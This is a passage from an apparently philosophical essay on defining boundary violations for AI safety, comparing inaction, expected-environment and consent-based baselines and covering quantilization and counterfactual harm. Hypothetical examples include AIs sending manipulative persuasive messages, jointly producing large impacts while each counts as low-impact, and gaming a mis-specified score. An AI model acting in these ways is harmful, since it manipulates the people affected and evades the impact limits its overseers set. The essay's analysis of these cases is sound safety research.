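- **Infinite divergence.** The AI's being on has probability 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is infinite. The same thing happens to a boundary model that treats intrusion as impossible. Armstrong and Levinstein consider bounded measures of divergence, and also consider comparing only a huge number of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.
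- **Effects of merely existing.** People may behave differently because they know that an AI is running, even if it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein would seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is active. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions.
- **Second attempts.** If the signal failed, people would probably just try again. The comparison world would then contain the same AI slightly later, and whatever it did in both worlds would drop out of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein point to possible ways of making the AI ignore these later attempts.

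The stepwise inaction baseline is the closest of the three to the main legal test, which is whether the victim would have been harmed but for the defendant's action. A court trying a burglar considers what would have happened if he had not entered the house, and does not need to consider a world in which he was never born.

### Omissions and inherited violations

The baselines disagree about who has caused what even in simple cases. This table shows whether each one counts the crossing or confinement against the system:

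| Case | Starting state | Never switched on | One omitted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease infects someone while the system withholds a cure | Yes | No | No |
| A sedative drip that the system started last week is still running | Yes | Yes | Not today |
| The system locks a prisoner in each night, replacing a human jailer | No | No | Yes |

Dalrymple's verdict on the cure agrees with the second and third columns. Another commenter asked whether he was sure, even if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. The objection is good because an infection changes a person's inside without going through their senses. The infection would not have crossed the boundary if the system had given the cure, so the crossing depends on what the system did.

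Dalrymple's claim that an omission has no counterfactual impact is true only if the omission is compared with doing nothing. Some philosophers think every causal claim contains such a contrast. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and has an allergic reaction. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed caused the reaction, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Similarly, withholding the cure rather than giving it leads to the infection, but withholding it rather than doing nothing makes no difference, because withholding it is doing nothing. On this view, choosing a baseline means choosing a contrast, and the facts about causation don't determine which one to choose.

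There is still a good reason to use inaction as the baseline. Lewis came to accept absences as causes, but absences are everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on law mentions that the Spanish Armada lost partly because no Martian spaceships came to help it. If omissions counted, everyone who failed to prevent an infection would have violated the patient's boundary. Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm, unless the person has a special status, has undertaken to help, or caused the danger.

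If the baseline omits only one step, leaving the sedative drip running today makes no difference, because the drip would also run if the system did nothing. If the comparison extends far enough ahead, it attributes the whole infusion to the act that started the drip last week. That is a reasonable account of causation, but it implies that a system that has harmed someone does nothing further wrong by letting the harm continue. The law would expect the system to help, because it caused the danger.

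The jailer case has the opposite problem. The prisoner was already locked in when the system came on, and the human jailer would have kept locking the door, so neither of the first two baselines detects a violation. The stepwise baseline does, because the man could walk out if the system left the door unlocked tonight. This seems right, since the system is now the one holding him. Only the stepwise baseline distinguishes between inheriting a violation and continuing it in this case.

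Every version of the inaction baseline also needs a definition of doing nothing. Suppose an AI controls a hospital ventilator and sends no command. The ventilator either keeps pumping or stops, depending on how the engineers set it up. The patient's death would be an act by the AI under one setting and an omission under the other, though the AI behaves identically. The law has a version of this problem. If we remove the defendant's act of destroying the life preserver, we still have to say what happens instead, and one possibility is that heavy seas destroy the preserver.

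Some acts work by removing a protection. An AI that destroys a patient's medicine puts nothing into the patient, but it lets the disease in. Courts often treat someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer as a cause of the drowning, though they sometimes treat such cases as omissions. Dalrymple's definition seems to count destroying the medicine as a piercing, since it increases prediction error. It is odd that destroying someone's medicine would count when destroying their food does not.

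### When a second intruder would have acted anyway

Suppose an AI and a burglar each set the agent's bit to 1 every day, and either alone would be enough. With the boundary model fixed as before, excess error is 6.64 bits a day. If we remove only one of them, it is still 6.64 bits, because the other still sets the bit. Neither has increased the error, so by Dalrymple's definition neither has pierced the boundary, even though it is breached every day.

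Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard legal example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Judges have found it absurd to conclude that neither fire was a cause. If two culpable people started the fires, the law holds both liable, and it almost always holds a culpable person liable even if the other fire was natural. Lewis thought these cases were poor tests of a theory of causation because people have no clear judgements about them. The legal view is the better guide for a rule meant to protect people from AI systems, because otherwise the rule would let an AI do anything that somebody else was about to do.

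In a related case, called preemption, the backup never acts. Two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. The dictator would have died either way, but only the one who fired killed him. Preemption also reduces the measured violation when the backup would have acted later. Suppose an AI intrudes every day for 100 days, and a burglar who would have started the same intrusion on the third day doesn't because the AI is already doing it. The agent suffers 664 bits of excess error, but without the AI it would have suffered about 651, so only 13 bits are attributed to the AI.

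Lewis's first reply was to trace a chain of events. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, but it does depend on her bullet being in flight, since by then the other assassin has given up. The bullet's flight depends on her aim, and this chain makes her a cause.

Chains fail if the backup is still on its way when the harm occurs. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. At every point in her rock's flight, the bottle would have broken even without it, because Billy's rock was right behind. In a later approach, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and consider what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. The bottle would have survived, so her throw was a cause. For boundaries, this means holding fixed that the burglar never reached the agent and then removing the AI.

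Another reply is to describe the harm more exactly. Under an approach in the commentary to the American Model Penal Code, the question is whether, without the act, the house would have burned down when, where and in the manner that it did. Two intruders usually leave different traces, and Critch's fully detailed variables would record them. But this precision makes almost everything a cause. If a victim dies more slowly because he ate dinner before drinking poison, the dinner counts as a cause of that exact death. Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds into coarse cells to exclude trivial differences, since everything an AI does physically alters the whole future. Cells that coarse may also hide which of two intruders did the damage.

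The case of the merging fires requires a further rule, since both fires reach the house. One option is to judge each fire as if the other were absent, so that each makes a difference. But this rule gives the wrong answer when the causes have to work together. In a design by Armstrong and Levinstein, two AIs, Alice and Bob, aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other, and each assesses its own impact as if the other were off. The laser would miss without both coordinates, so each AI counts as low impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid.

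Armstrong and Levinstein intend this as a way to get something useful from low-impact systems. But the same reasoning would clear two AIs that each supplied half of a two-part poison. They also warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and suggest, as a patch, making each indifferent to the others' existence and outputs. That might stop AIs from coordinating deliberately, but the laser design also relies on each AI being indifferent to the other.

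So we have to imagine the other intruder absent in one case and present in the other. A more permissive rule counts an act as a cause if it makes a difference under some possible setting of the other factors. This covers both the fires and the poison, but it also counts acts that are not causes. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the strategy counterfactual theories use for overdetermination and preemption fails in other cases, including "switches". Suppose the front and back doors of a house are both open, and an AI redirects a burglar from the front to the back. If we hold fixed that nobody came through the front, then without the AI nobody would have broken in, so the AI seems to have caused a break-in that would have happened anyway.

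Lawyers have also tried dropping the comparison with a single counterfactual world. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire belongs to a sufficient set of its own, so both are causes. This test determines whether an intruder was a cause, but not how many bits to attribute to it.

The Shapley value, which Critch suggested for sorting boundary features into actions and perceptions, could divide the bits among the parties. Each party's share is the average difference it makes across every order in which the parties could arrive. In the one-bit example, the AI and the burglar together raise excess error by 6.56 bits a day, so each is assigned 3.28. Two systems that each supply half of a poison causing the same increase would also be assigned 3.28 each. However, the shares shrink as the number of intruders grows,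 and each of a thousand intruders would be assigned almost nothing. The law avoids this by holding each wrongdoer liable for the full harm.

The philosopher Peter Menzies proposed setting the other factors to their most normal values. Burglars normally stay away, so we imagine the burglar absent, and the AI's act then makes a difference. The two-part poison needs no adjustment, because the victim would have been safe if either system had held back. The proposal also handles a bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the permissive rule, the bodyguard counts as having saved a life, because the antidote would have mattered if there had been poison. Poisoning is not normal, so Menzies would leave the coffee unpoisoned and give the bodyguard no credit.

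Critics doubt that any single, well-defined notion of normality can give clear verdicts. What is statistically normal can differ from what is morally or legally normal. If the burglar comes every day, his presence is statistically normal, and the AI that breaks in alongside him once again makes no difference.

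## The view that the baseline is the agent's expected environment

Dalrymple also relies on a notion of what is normal. His definition uses a model of a typical person, and several of his answers in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* depend on whether an influence is among the conditions people usually encounter. This suggests another baseline, the range of surroundings that evolution and experience have prepared an agent for. A flow violates the agent's boundary when it falls outside that range. Manufacturers rate machines similarly. If a pump is rated for water up to 60 °C, we can tell that 90 °C is too hot without attributing preferences to the pump.

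This baseline can also apply to sensory input. Critch's formula exempts perception altogether, but a sight or sound can be far outside the range that eyes and ears normally handle.

### Speech, damaging sound and advertising

Dalrymple thinks that talking to someone probably doesn't pierce their boundary, even if it distracts them. A sound pierces the boundary if it causes damage, by which he means a change inside the person that we can't model well as a change of mental state. A blast that causes concussion would be an example. A stimulus can also pierce the boundary by exceeding the "operating conditions" of the senses. Here he mentions certain superstimuli, exaggerated stimuli that provoke a stronger response than the natural ones they imitate.

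He treats gifts similarly. If someone gives you food that you would have bought anyway, they probably haven't violated your boundary, as long as the food is not "out-of-distribution" and you have as much control as usual over whether to accept it.

Advertising is a harder case. Suppose someone offers you a bad trade, knowing that you will accept because of an ad you have just seen. Dalrymple says this is definitely not a violation, because the person exploits your tendencies without having corrupted them. If the same person also showed you the ad, he says "maybe". Showing you the ad is not a violation if a model of "typical in-distribution human interactions" predicts its effect on your decisions well, but showing you an unprecedented superstimulus would be. Dalrymple admits that the familiar patterns in advertising "are already pretty bad", and he calls this a weak point of the boundaries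 concept.

Dalrymple suggests extra rules to cover psychological harm. One would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Supervisory AIs of about human level would reject any proposed action that they could interpret as a meaningful message. Another would use a criterion for deception. This requires modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he grants is not entirely accurate.

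Neither rule refers to the expected environment, and the ban on messages would stop a system from warning someone about a fire. The baseline itself seems impossible to fix on this point, because it measures how unfamiliar an influence is, and a familiar ad can still do harm.

### Surprise as a score

One way to make "outside the expected range" exact is to use surprisal, the −log p that gave 6.64 bits for each failed attempt to leave the house encased in concrete. Surprisal is central to active inference, a neuroscience theory in which organisms perceive and act to keep their surprise low. *Inference of affordances and active motor control in simulated agents* defines the surprise of a sensory state s as −log p(s | m), where m is the organism's model of the world. *Multiscale integration* explains that this quantity measures how uncharacteristic or unexpected the state is. It is different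 from the feeling of being surprised.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, illustrate how surprisal depends on the kind of organism. For a human, the surprisal of a body temperature of 37 °C is low and that of 10 °C is very high. Being in the deep sea has low surprisal for a whale and high surprisal for a human.

We can't identify boundary violations just by setting a threshold on the surprisal of what the agent perceives, because any threshold low enough to flag a deafening bang could also flag ordinary speech. If each word has a surprisal of 8 bits given the words before it, a 20-word sentence has 160 bits, while a bang with a probability of one in a million has only about 20.

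*Novelty or Surprise?* discusses a similar case, a television showing random "snow". If the screen has 1,000 dots, each equally likely to be black or white, every frame has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but the snow does nothing to the viewer. We could subtract the source's average surprisal, which would bring the snow down to zero. Or we could use Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs and is very low for snow. But a good lesson changes beliefs a great deal, so a threshold on Bayesian surprise would classify good teaching as a boundary violation before most advertising.

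### Quantilization

One can limit how far the sender departs from ordinary behaviour instead of scoring each message. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to do this in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, γ, by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.

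The method comes with a guarantee that takes only a few lines to derive. The quantilizer keeps the best actions until their probabilities under γ add up to q, and discards the rest. It then samples from the ones it kept. Their probabilities have to sum to 1 instead of q, so each one becomes γ(a)/q, except that an action right at the cut-off may get less. The discarded actions get zero. Writing Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing action a, we have, for every action:

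Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states this as a lemma. Now let c(a) be any cost that the utility function leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, which matters for boundaries because nobody can list all the ways a message might harm someone. *When to use quantilization* explains why no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes some action much more likely than γ does, all of the hidden cost might lie in that action.

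Suppose an AI writes messages to persuade a person to renew a subscription. Let γ be the messages that people ordinarily send her, and suppose one in 1,000 of them is manipulative and costs her £200. Ordinary messages cost her 20p each on average. With q = 0.1, the AI chooses at random from the tenth of ordinary messages that are most likely to persuade her. In the worst case, all the manipulative messages are in that tenth, so one message in 100 is manipulative and the average cost is £2. An AI that always sent the most persuasive message might manipulate her every time, costing her £200 a message.

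A message that nobody would ordinarily send has probability zero under γ, so the quantilizer never sends it, which rules out the unprecedented superstimulus. The limit also means that, for any message the AI might send, a reader who expects ordinary messages is at most log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits more surprised than one who expects the quantilizer.

Best-of-N selection, a common way of getting better answers from language models, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that this multiplies the weight of a response at quantile u of the score by N·u^(N−1), which is never more than N. With N = 10, the expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the ordinary level. This is the same limit as with q = 0.1, but best-of-10 picks from the top tenth only about 65% of the time.

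### What the bound leaves out

The guarantee depends entirely on the base distribution. Suppose one ordinary message in ten is a manipulative ad, and these ads are also the most persuasive messages. An AI that draws from the most persuasive tenth then sends only manipulative ads. The bound still holds, since ten times one in ten is one, but it gives the person no protection. Selection makes the weak point in Dalrymple's view worse, because every message is still in-distribution while the person receives ten times as much manipulation as before.

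MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the most persuasive tenth of messages all play on the reader's fears. One frightening message may be harmless, and the chance of five in a row from ordinary senders, if they choose independently, is one in 100,000. An AI that quantilizes each message separately sends five in a row every time. If harm adds up from message to message, the total is still at most 10 times the ordinary total, but if the harm comes from the run of five, it is 100,000 times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of choices by assuming that costs are independent, but that assumption looks doubtful for a campaign of persuasion.

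The derivation also assumes that an action's hidden effects can only be harmful. Ordinary messages also have hidden benefits, such as warning someone or cheering them up with a joke, and a quantilizer that selects for renewals may lose these. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better on the designer's goal than systems that maximised the score. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat imitation of human players in a game about making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only one of the three for which the theory offers a guarantee. So there is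 decent evidence that staying near ordinary behaviour limits the damage from a bad objective, but little evidence that selecting high-scoring actions from that behaviour works better than imitating it.

In practice, designers would have to learn γ from examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows, for a closely related method, that staying close to a learned model of trusted behaviour constrains a system very little in novel situations.

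### Whose expectations count

Surprisal and quantilization both need a probability distribution, so someone has to choose whose to use. For example, a woman whose husband hits her on nine evenings out of ten has come to expect it, and one day she receives a letter from a friend she thought was dead. A good standard would count the beatings as a violation but not the letter, even though she expects the beatings and not the letter.

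Suppose she would have put the chance of such a letter arriving today at one in 10,000. In the whole population, one person in 100,000 gets a letter like this on a given day, and one in 1,000 suffers a beating on a given evening. A neighbour helped the friend to send the letter and hears the beatings through the wall. With these made-up figures, the surprisal in bits is:

| Whose expectation | The letter | A beating |
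|---|---|---|
| The woman's own | 13.3 | 0.15 |
| The neighbour's | 0 | 0.15 |
| The population's | 16.6 | 10 |
| Based on what our ancestors usually met | Very high | Fairly low |
| Based on what her body needs | Low | High |

Measured against the woman's own expectations, the letter counts as a far greater intrusion than a beating. Even an evening without a beating scores 3.32 bits, more than twenty times the score of an evening with one. These results hold even when nobody has deliberately tried to change what she expects.

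Using the agent's own expectations as the baseline can also be too demanding of other people. Someone who expected silence could treat every remark as a violation. Lakin has a related worry that we can "get mugged too easily" if we let other agents tell us where their boundaries are. He advises people who are distracted by speech to become less distractible. But he makes an exception when self-defence is not enough, such as when someone blows an airhorn in another person's ear and society agrees to blame whoever blew it. That agreement is a norm that applies whether or not the victim expected the airhorn.

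### Preferences written as predictions

Defenders of active inference can answer both cases with a reply they developed to an older objection. If organisms minimise surprise, the objection goes, people should be content to sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, answer that surprise is always relative to a model. A human's model includes an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, so starving in a dark room is very surprising, however predictable the darkness is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a dark room might be less surprising to a bat.

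In this formalism, an agent's model m assigns high probability to the states the agent wants to reach. The utility of a state s is ln P(s | m), so a desired state has low surprise by definition. If the woman longed to hear from her friend, the letter is unsurprising in this technical sense, and the beatings remain surprising however often they happen. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also derive a preference for novelty. In their formula, the value of a plan is its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes, so an agent seeks variety when the options are about equally good. They suggest this is why people like more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

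These are the verdicts we wanted, but they come from her preferences. P(s | m) no longer describes what she thinks will happen tonight, and a score of −log P is the utility with its sign reversed. Lundh (2026), in a review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, finds it hard to follow the redescription of preferred states as beliefs, at least for bacteria, and stresses that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. The reply also creates a serious problem for boundaries, because Critch wanted a standard that observers could apply without working out what the agent prefers, and this version requires them to work that out. It also fails if the woman has given up wanting anything better.

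### What the body cannot get used to

In the AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who studies systems made up of humans and AIs, describes "fixed priors", expectations that evolution built into animals and that never adapt. If your body temperature drops, your brain can't just update its model and be content with the cold. Other expectations come from experience. Kulveit's example is that children in unstable surroundings learn different expectations about risk.

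Bruineberg and colleagues similarly distinguish what an organism predicts from what they call the bodily distribution, which describes the conditions it needs to stay viable. They imagine someone with a temperature of 39.8 °C who adjusts so fully that they come to expect it. The person would be less surprised by the temperature but wouldn't survive for long. In the same way, the woman can learn to expect a broken rib, but the injury would harm her just as much.

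Calling this the standard of our evolutionary past is ambiguous, because that phrase covers two standards that disagree. Our ancestors often met violence, famine and infection, but never letters or vaccines. Under a standard based on how often they met something, a vaccine would count as a violation and a beating would not. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* raised a good test case. Cells let in both nutrients and some viruses, and we have to explain why only the viruses are a violation without referring to preferences. Past exposure can't explain it, because cells have a long history with both. The difference is that nutrients keep the cell going, while viruses may destroy it.

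This brings in the norm that the organism should stay viable. The norm is modest enough that most people would accept it, and observers can often check whether it is met without asking the agent. But it covers too little. If the husband never touched his wife but read her mail and insulted her every evening, her temperature might stay at 37 °C. Bruineberg and colleagues describe an organism as regulating itself by the norm of "its own viability or flourishing more generally". Flourishing would cover the insults, but we would then need an account of what human flourishing is.

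### The observer and the population

Using an outside observer's expectations avoids the problem of victims who have adapted to their abuse, but it makes the judgement depend on what the observer knows. A neighbour who knows that a woman is regularly beaten is no more surprised by the beatings than she is. An observer who could predict everything would find no violations. Lakin came to doubt that piercing is objective, partly because it isn't visible from every perspective.

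The natural fix is to give the observer only general knowledge of how people live, which amounts to using the population's expectations. This seems closest to what Dalrymple means by "typical". It registers the beatings, at 10 bits each, because it compares the woman's evenings with other people's. But the letter scores 16.6 bits, so any threshold low enough to classify the beatings as violations would also classify the letter as one. And if beatings happened on one evening in four throughout society, each would score only 2 bits. Advertising is a case of this kind, because the whole population has got used to it.

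Defenders can reply that the reference should be behaviour that is trusted, not merely common. MIRI's summary stresses that quantilization depends strongly on how one specifies γ, and the designer need not include every message that people actually send. If the designer removes the manipulative ads, a quantilizer will never send them. But then the designer has already judged which ads are manipulative, and the quantilizer only applies that judgement. Carey's guarantees need a similar assumption, that the demonstrations do not carry too much hidden cost on average. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption, which is the one in dispute for advertising, on the ground that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but ought not to leave out mistakes that they themselves often make.

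The reference could also come from the law. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* pointed out that some boundaries, such as property rights and the sovereignty of towns, vary with culture, law and custom. The commenter saw this as an advantage, since developers could build systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. On that approach, the beatings are violations wherever the law forbids them, however common they are locally, and the letter is not a violation. But this is because the husband has a duty not to hit his wife and the friend has a right to write to her, which would be true even if nobody had any expectations about either.

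## The view that consent or duty sets the baseline

If the husband's duty and the friend's right settle those two cases, nobody's expectations affect the verdict. Some people think no physical or statistical baseline could settle such cases, because identical flows can be permitted from one person and forbidden from another.

Critch's example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, illustrates this. Suppose the DNA that Alex passes to Bailey comes in four equally likely variants, and nothing Bailey senses reveals which one is coming. After the transfer, Bailey's inside shows which variant Alex carried, so infiltration is 2 bits. It would still be 2 bits if Alex had punctured Bailey's membrane and pushed the DNA through.

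In the peaceful exchange, before any DNA enters, Bailey senses Alex, Bailey's decision rule returns "open", and the membrane opens. In the puncture, the DNA enters without the rule ever returning "open". In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch says a crossing is not a violation if it leaves the other organism's decision rule running and goes ahead as that rule decides. The rule has to produce the opening, but it doesn't have to predict everything that comes in, since Bailey's rule can't predict which variant will arrive.

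This is a weak kind of consent. Many viruses get into a cell by attaching to a receptor on its surface, after which the cell draws them in. The cell's rule was running, and it returned "open". Critch could reply that the virus then wrecks the cell, so the rule doesn't keep running for long. That reply doesn't cover a patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied about the diagnosis. The lie came in through the patient's ears, and the patient's own rule produced the yes. The rule would also produce a yes if an AI had gradually shaped what the patient wanted.

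### The surgeon and the unfinished protocols

Dalrymple has a practical reason to want consent in the theory. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he imagines a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a cancerous tumour. An AI that only protected boundaries would block the incision, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could override it.

Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" is meant to fix this. In Lakin's rough paraphrase, if you find and follow the boundary protocol, all cooperation with other agents will be safe. Dalrymple thinks protocols would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if they worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. According to Lakin's post *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution*, Critch had explained the idea in conversation but had not written about it online.

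So there is no definition to test yet, but the surgeon example shows some of what one would need. It would have to limit what consent covers, because a patient who agrees to have a tumour removed has not agreed to lose a kidney. It would also have to cover people who can't answer. An unconscious patient's decision rule returns neither yes nor no, so consent alone can't justify emergency surgery. Doctors operate in that case because they have a duty of care.

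### Harm compared with a default action

Researchers who define harm have run into the same need for a standard of what someone was supposed to do. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a "default action". If U is the person's utility, the harm done by an act is:

harm = average of max(0, U under the default action − U as things turned out)

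The average is over the ways the default action might have turned out, given everything that did happen. Taking the maximum with zero keeps cases in which the default would have been worse from cancelling cases in which it would have been better.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, but half of the people treatment 2 kills would have lived without it. If survival counts as 1, death as 0 and no treatment is the default, treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and treatment 1 has none. Treatment 2 also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, so both treatments have a net expected benefit of 0.3.

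Richens and colleagues then vary the default by comparing a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 with a passing bystander who has no duty of care. Neither gives any treatment, and in each case the patient dies. The table adds a doctor who follows guidelines recommending treatment 2 and whose patient dies of an allergic reaction. The figures follow from the survival rates above if each treatment works independently of whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

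| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor gives nothing | Treatment 1 | 0.6 |
| The bystander gives nothing | No treatment | 0 |
| The doctor gives treatment 2, as the guidelines say | Treatment 2 | 0 |
| The doctor gives treatment 2, as the guidelines say | No treatment | 0.5 |

The doctor and the bystander in the top two rows behave identically, and their patients die of the same disease. Only the default differs, and it differs because the doctor had a duty. The bottom two rows describe the same event. Richens and colleagues would use the last row to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, because the expectation that the doctor would give it doesn't affect the answer. They treat the choice of default as part of the question and say they have no general method for choosing one.

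### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, attach the default to the outcome. An act harms someone under their definition if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up with less than a default utility.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation lets one hold some facts fixed as they actually were, as in the case of Suzy's and Billy's rocks. For "strict harm" they also require that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

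The default utility is meant to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them. But he had no claim to the clubs, so the default is that he has none, and Batman does not harm him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a waiter who gets no tip, which they would count as harm in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in every version. They give no method for choosing the default, and they regard disputes over euthanasia as disputes about what the default should be.

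They object to default actions because of cases like the allergic reaction. If the guidelines set the default, a doctor who follows them can't have harmed the patient, even though the drug killed the patient. Richens and colleagues can reply that one should use a different default for that question, as they do in the last row of the table.

A default utility works less well for the doctor and the bystander. Suppose both stand at the same bedside, either could save the patient, and neither does. The patient has one outcome and one default. If the default is survival, both have harmed the patient, and if it is death, neither has. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with context, but the doctor and the bystander share the same context. Richens and colleagues raise a related objection using the example of a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if his officer attempts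 a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier, who dies. That sharpshooter harmed him, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of death. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer also counts as having harmed him.

The default action therefore seems better for judging conduct, because different people can have different defaults in the same situation. We can adapt it to boundaries by counting bits instead of utility, so that an act is a violation if it lets in more bits than the default action would have. Consent and duty change the default. Once a patient has agreed to an operation, the default is the operation as agreed, so a surgeon who removes only the tumour lets in no more than the default. Withholding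 the cure, in the earlier discussion of inaction, is a violation if the system had a duty to treat the patient, and not otherwise.

The change from utility to bits matters because violation and harm do not always occur together. Lakin counts injecting harmless saline into someone's arm as a violation. A surgeon who cured a patient by secretly operating on them against their will would do no harm under either definition, but would still have violated the patient.

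### Sovereignty plus contracts

Lakin believes that boundaries can supply the default that Richens and colleagues leave open. He assumes we can't rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. If Alice can't control Bob, all she can do is mind her own business, and some things are Bob's alone to do. Lakin calls this "individual sovereignty" and thinks Markov blankets could define it precisely. People then add a finite number of agreements, each limited in scope. For example, a patient agrees to pay, a doctor agrees to treat, and a larger power such as a government enforces the contract. Lakin suggests that sovereignty and contracts together may be enough to determine all moral defaults.

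This view gives sensible answers to the medical cases. The bystander has no contract, so the default is to do nothing, whereas the doctor's contract makes treatment the default. When a patient agrees to treatment 2 and dies of an allergic reaction, the treatment has harmed them without violating their boundary, which seems right.

The premise that people can't control others is weaker than the answers. Robbers and kidnappers force people to do things, so "can't control" is either false or means "may not control", which is already a moral claim. Lakin's word "unworkable" suggests a more practical reading, that force is too unreliable to depend on. That may be true among people of roughly equal strength, but it gives no protection against an AI powerful enough to make force reliable. Protection from such an AI is the reason Lakin and Dalrymple want boundaries.

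Lakin also has to explain duties that people never explicitly accepted, such as the legal duty in some places to rescue strangers. He says that everyone "agrees" to such laws by living there. But if living somewhere counts as agreement, then a woman born under a law that lets husbands beat their wives has agreed to that law too.

### When a yes does not count

People also say yes because somebody has threatened them. When a robber threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your wallet, his words reach you through perception, and you hand it over by following your own decision rule. Neither the count of bits nor Critch's criterion classifies the threat as a violation. To avoid treating this as valid consent, a consent standard needs an account of coercion, and the most influential account itself uses a baseline.

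Robert Nozick gave that account in his 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that threats and offers have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but it could be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell them apart, we compare the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with what Nozick called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their valuables don't normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat. People who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one, so a travel agent is making an offer.

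"Normal" and "expected" can each refer to a prediction or a moral standard. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. As with the woman who has come to expect her husband's violence, the statistical baseline favours the person who does the beating.

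When the two baselines conflict, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only then, and proposed using them in every case. According to the encyclopedia, this would make it coercive for an employer to warn that shirkers will lose their jobs, since most workers would like to be paid for doing nothing. Alan Wertheimer's account is more plausible and openly moral. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights, and the threat is coercive if they have no reasonable choice except to give in.

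A moral baseline also fits the case of a rescuer who will pull a drowning man out only on some condition. According to *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick's essay, the proposal is a threat if rescue is the normal routine and an offer if it isn't. As with the doctor and the bystander, a lifeguard who demanded money first would be threatening the man, while a passing sailor might only be making him an ugly offer. The handout presents the moral reading as unconvincing, and suggests keeping a morally neutral baseline and calling some offers immoral.

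David Zimmerman tried to avoid a moral baseline. Suppose an employer offers a destitute islander a job that pays just enough to live on, and also stops anyone on the island from building boats. The islander is better off with the job than without it, but Zimmerman compares the job with the situation the islander would face if the employer didn't interfere, which might include sailing home. This baseline resembles the inaction baseline and doesn't require a list of rights. It also seems to handle the case of the slave, since there would be no beating without the owner's interference. But it can't explain why the lifeguard differs from the sailor, because neither put the man in the water.

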